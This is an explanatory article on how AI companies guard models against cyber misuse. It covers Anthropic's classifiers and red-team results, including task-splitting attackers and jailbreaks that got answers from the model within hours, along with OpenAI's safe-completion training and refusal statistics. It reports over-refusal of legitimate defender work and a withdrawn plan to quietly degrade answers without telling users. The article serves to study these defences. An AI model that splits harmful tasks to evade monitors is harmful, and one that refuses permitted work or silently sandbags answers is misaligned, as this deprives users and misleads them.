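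Anthropic tested the safeguards with an automated attacker that could divide a task into parts over as many as 400 turns. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. One outside tester, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers reacted not only to suspicious words but also to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. A defence against decomposition needs to recognise such patterns, at least when all the pieces are in one session.

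Resistance to public jailbreaks again did not reliably predict resistance to new ones. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plain and disguised with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote its own attacks and got answers to single requests within hours. After about two more days, the institute got the model through some steps of longer tasks, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete them before the release.

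On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws in a browser component, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. The number of flagged runs doesn't show whether the flags came before anything dangerous existed or after most of the attack had been built.

The classifiers also block some legitimate work by design, because they cover dual-use tasks that defenders need. Anthropic directs these users to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. It acknowledges putting coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw the fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

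Telling users about the switch matters because they could otherwise mistake the weaker model's answer for the best available. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had planned an exception for some requests about developing advanced AI models. The company would have made Fable 5 less effective on those requests without telling the user, but it withdrew the exception within 48 hours.

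Anthropic made a finer distinction with Claude Opus 5, released in July. According to Cyber Security News, the model may look for flaws in source code, but by default its classifiers block penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and writing programs that exploit a flaw. This distinction is based on what the user asks the model to produce, so it relies less on inferring the user's intent. But attackers must find a flaw before they can exploit it, so the permitted searches are still of some use to them.

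### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI has applied a similar principle to training the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that o3 answered one request for hazardous technical details but refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious words. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, so its behaviour depended heavily on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training goal to giving as much help as the safety rules allow.

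The method, called safe-completion training, builds on deliberative alignment. In the worked examples, the model chooses among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, a reply then earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A constructive alternative can count as helpful even if it doesn't give users what they asked for. Here are some invented scores for replies to a dual-use request.

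| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

PurpCode scores any refusal of a secure-coding task at 0.8, which can make refusing the easier choice. With the multiplied reward here, a bare refusal scores low, which encourages the model to offer something safe and useful. Multiplication is also risky because, in this example, a reply with slightly too much detail scores higher than a bare refusal. The result therefore depends on how severely the grader marks small violations.

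Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so a smaller experiment comparing two models that differed only in the type of safety training is more informative about the method's effect. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones.

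The new model also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain is expected, because the training rewards offering a useful alternative, which the scale marks as a 3, while a bare refusal gets the lowest mark. In paired comparisons, human reviewers found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%, and they rated 90% and 87% of the replies safe, respectively.

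Yuan and colleagues name cybersecurity as a subject where a choice between complying and refusing works badly, but they don't report it separately in their main results, and their detailed case study is about biology. The approach seems well suited to some coding requests. A model can explain a type of flaw and supply the repair without providing an attack. Vulnerable code is an even easier case, because the flaw is in the answer whatever the user intended. Defenders would also have less need to convince the model that they are authorised. In the study of student defenders, trying to do so made refusals more likely.

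The approach is less suited to requests for working security tools. General guidance can satisfy a curious reader, but a defender checking whether a repair holds may need a program that attempts the attack. Harm can also depend on how the answer is used. The same script for copying a folder to a remote server every night could serve for a backup or a theft. If an attacker splits a harmful task into separate requests, each reply could earn full marks for safety and helpfulness unless the grader also considered what the earlier replies had supplied.

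The method still gives some weight to intent. If a user openly says they want to cause harm, the rules require the model to refuse even general information it would give to others.

### What the companies report about coding and conversations

Anthropic's June 2026 card gives these percentages for the test of malicious and legitimate requests in Claude Code. A later card gives slightly different figures for Mythos 5.

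| Model | Malicious requests refused | Harmless and dual-use requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4 | 91.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6 | 97.3 |

Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5, refused more of both kinds of request than Mythos 5 did. When Fable 5 hands a defender's request to Opus 4.8, the defender therefore gets a weaker model that is also somewhat more likely to refuse. But the differences are small. Each category has only 61 prompts, each repeated ten times, so a difference of five percentage points corresponds to about three prompts.

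Anthropic ran this test without Fable 5's classifiers to measure the model's own behaviour, so the 99.6% doesn't describe the public product. Because the classifiers block dual-use security work by design, the public product would presumably complete far fewer of the legitimate tasks.

For multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user in conversation with the tested model. Fable 5's single-turn and multi-turn scores on suicide and self-harm differed widely. Without a system prompt, it gave harmless replies to 99.34% of single messages that might indicate risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of conversations (±14 points). Some of the gap arises because appropriate behaviour is a stricter standard than harmlessness. Anthropic's consumer system prompt raised the multi-turn score to 96%. The generic safety prompt in the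 MOCHA experiment achieved much less, but Anthropic had revised its prompt to correct specific failures it had seen.

Reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5 could take accumulated harm into account. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a deceptive influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones had supplied. Coding tasks split into parts require the same judgement, though this example involved no programming.

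Results for later models are mixed. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for example by asking what something is for before starting work. It also says that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in conversations. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled conversations about as well as Mythos 5 but did somewhat worse on single harmful requests.

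OpenAI's main published figure for disguised coding requests comes from *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement made shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are refusal rates and don't measure how often the defences succeeded. *Path to Astra* attributes the improvement to new training techniques but doesn't describe them. It also doesn't give the number of requests or the share that were multi-turn.

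OpenAI states in the model's system card that the improvement extends to longer sequences of messages and actions. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of security requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and the monitoring system can use evidence from more than one conversation. This provides some of the information that a model lacks when a harmful project is split across sessions, but an innocent user flagged by mistake will also remain flagged in later conversations.

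OpenAI reports that Astra unnecessarily refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, but it expected the safeguards at launch to hinder defenders more than it ultimately wants. Both can be true because the system around a model can block more requests even if the model itself refuses fewer. Fortune (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help finding and patching a flaw and is mistaken for an attacker. *Path to Astra* does not give a rate for such errors to compare with the 91.5%.

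The make-up of the training sets is also private. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's outline of its cybersecurity classifiers doesn't give the number of examples, the share that are conversations, or how many harmless security requests balance the attacks. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system, which is reasonable because a full description could help attackers find gaps. But this secrecy also means outside researchers can't tell how much of Astra's or Fable 5's resistance comes from training on jailbreaks.
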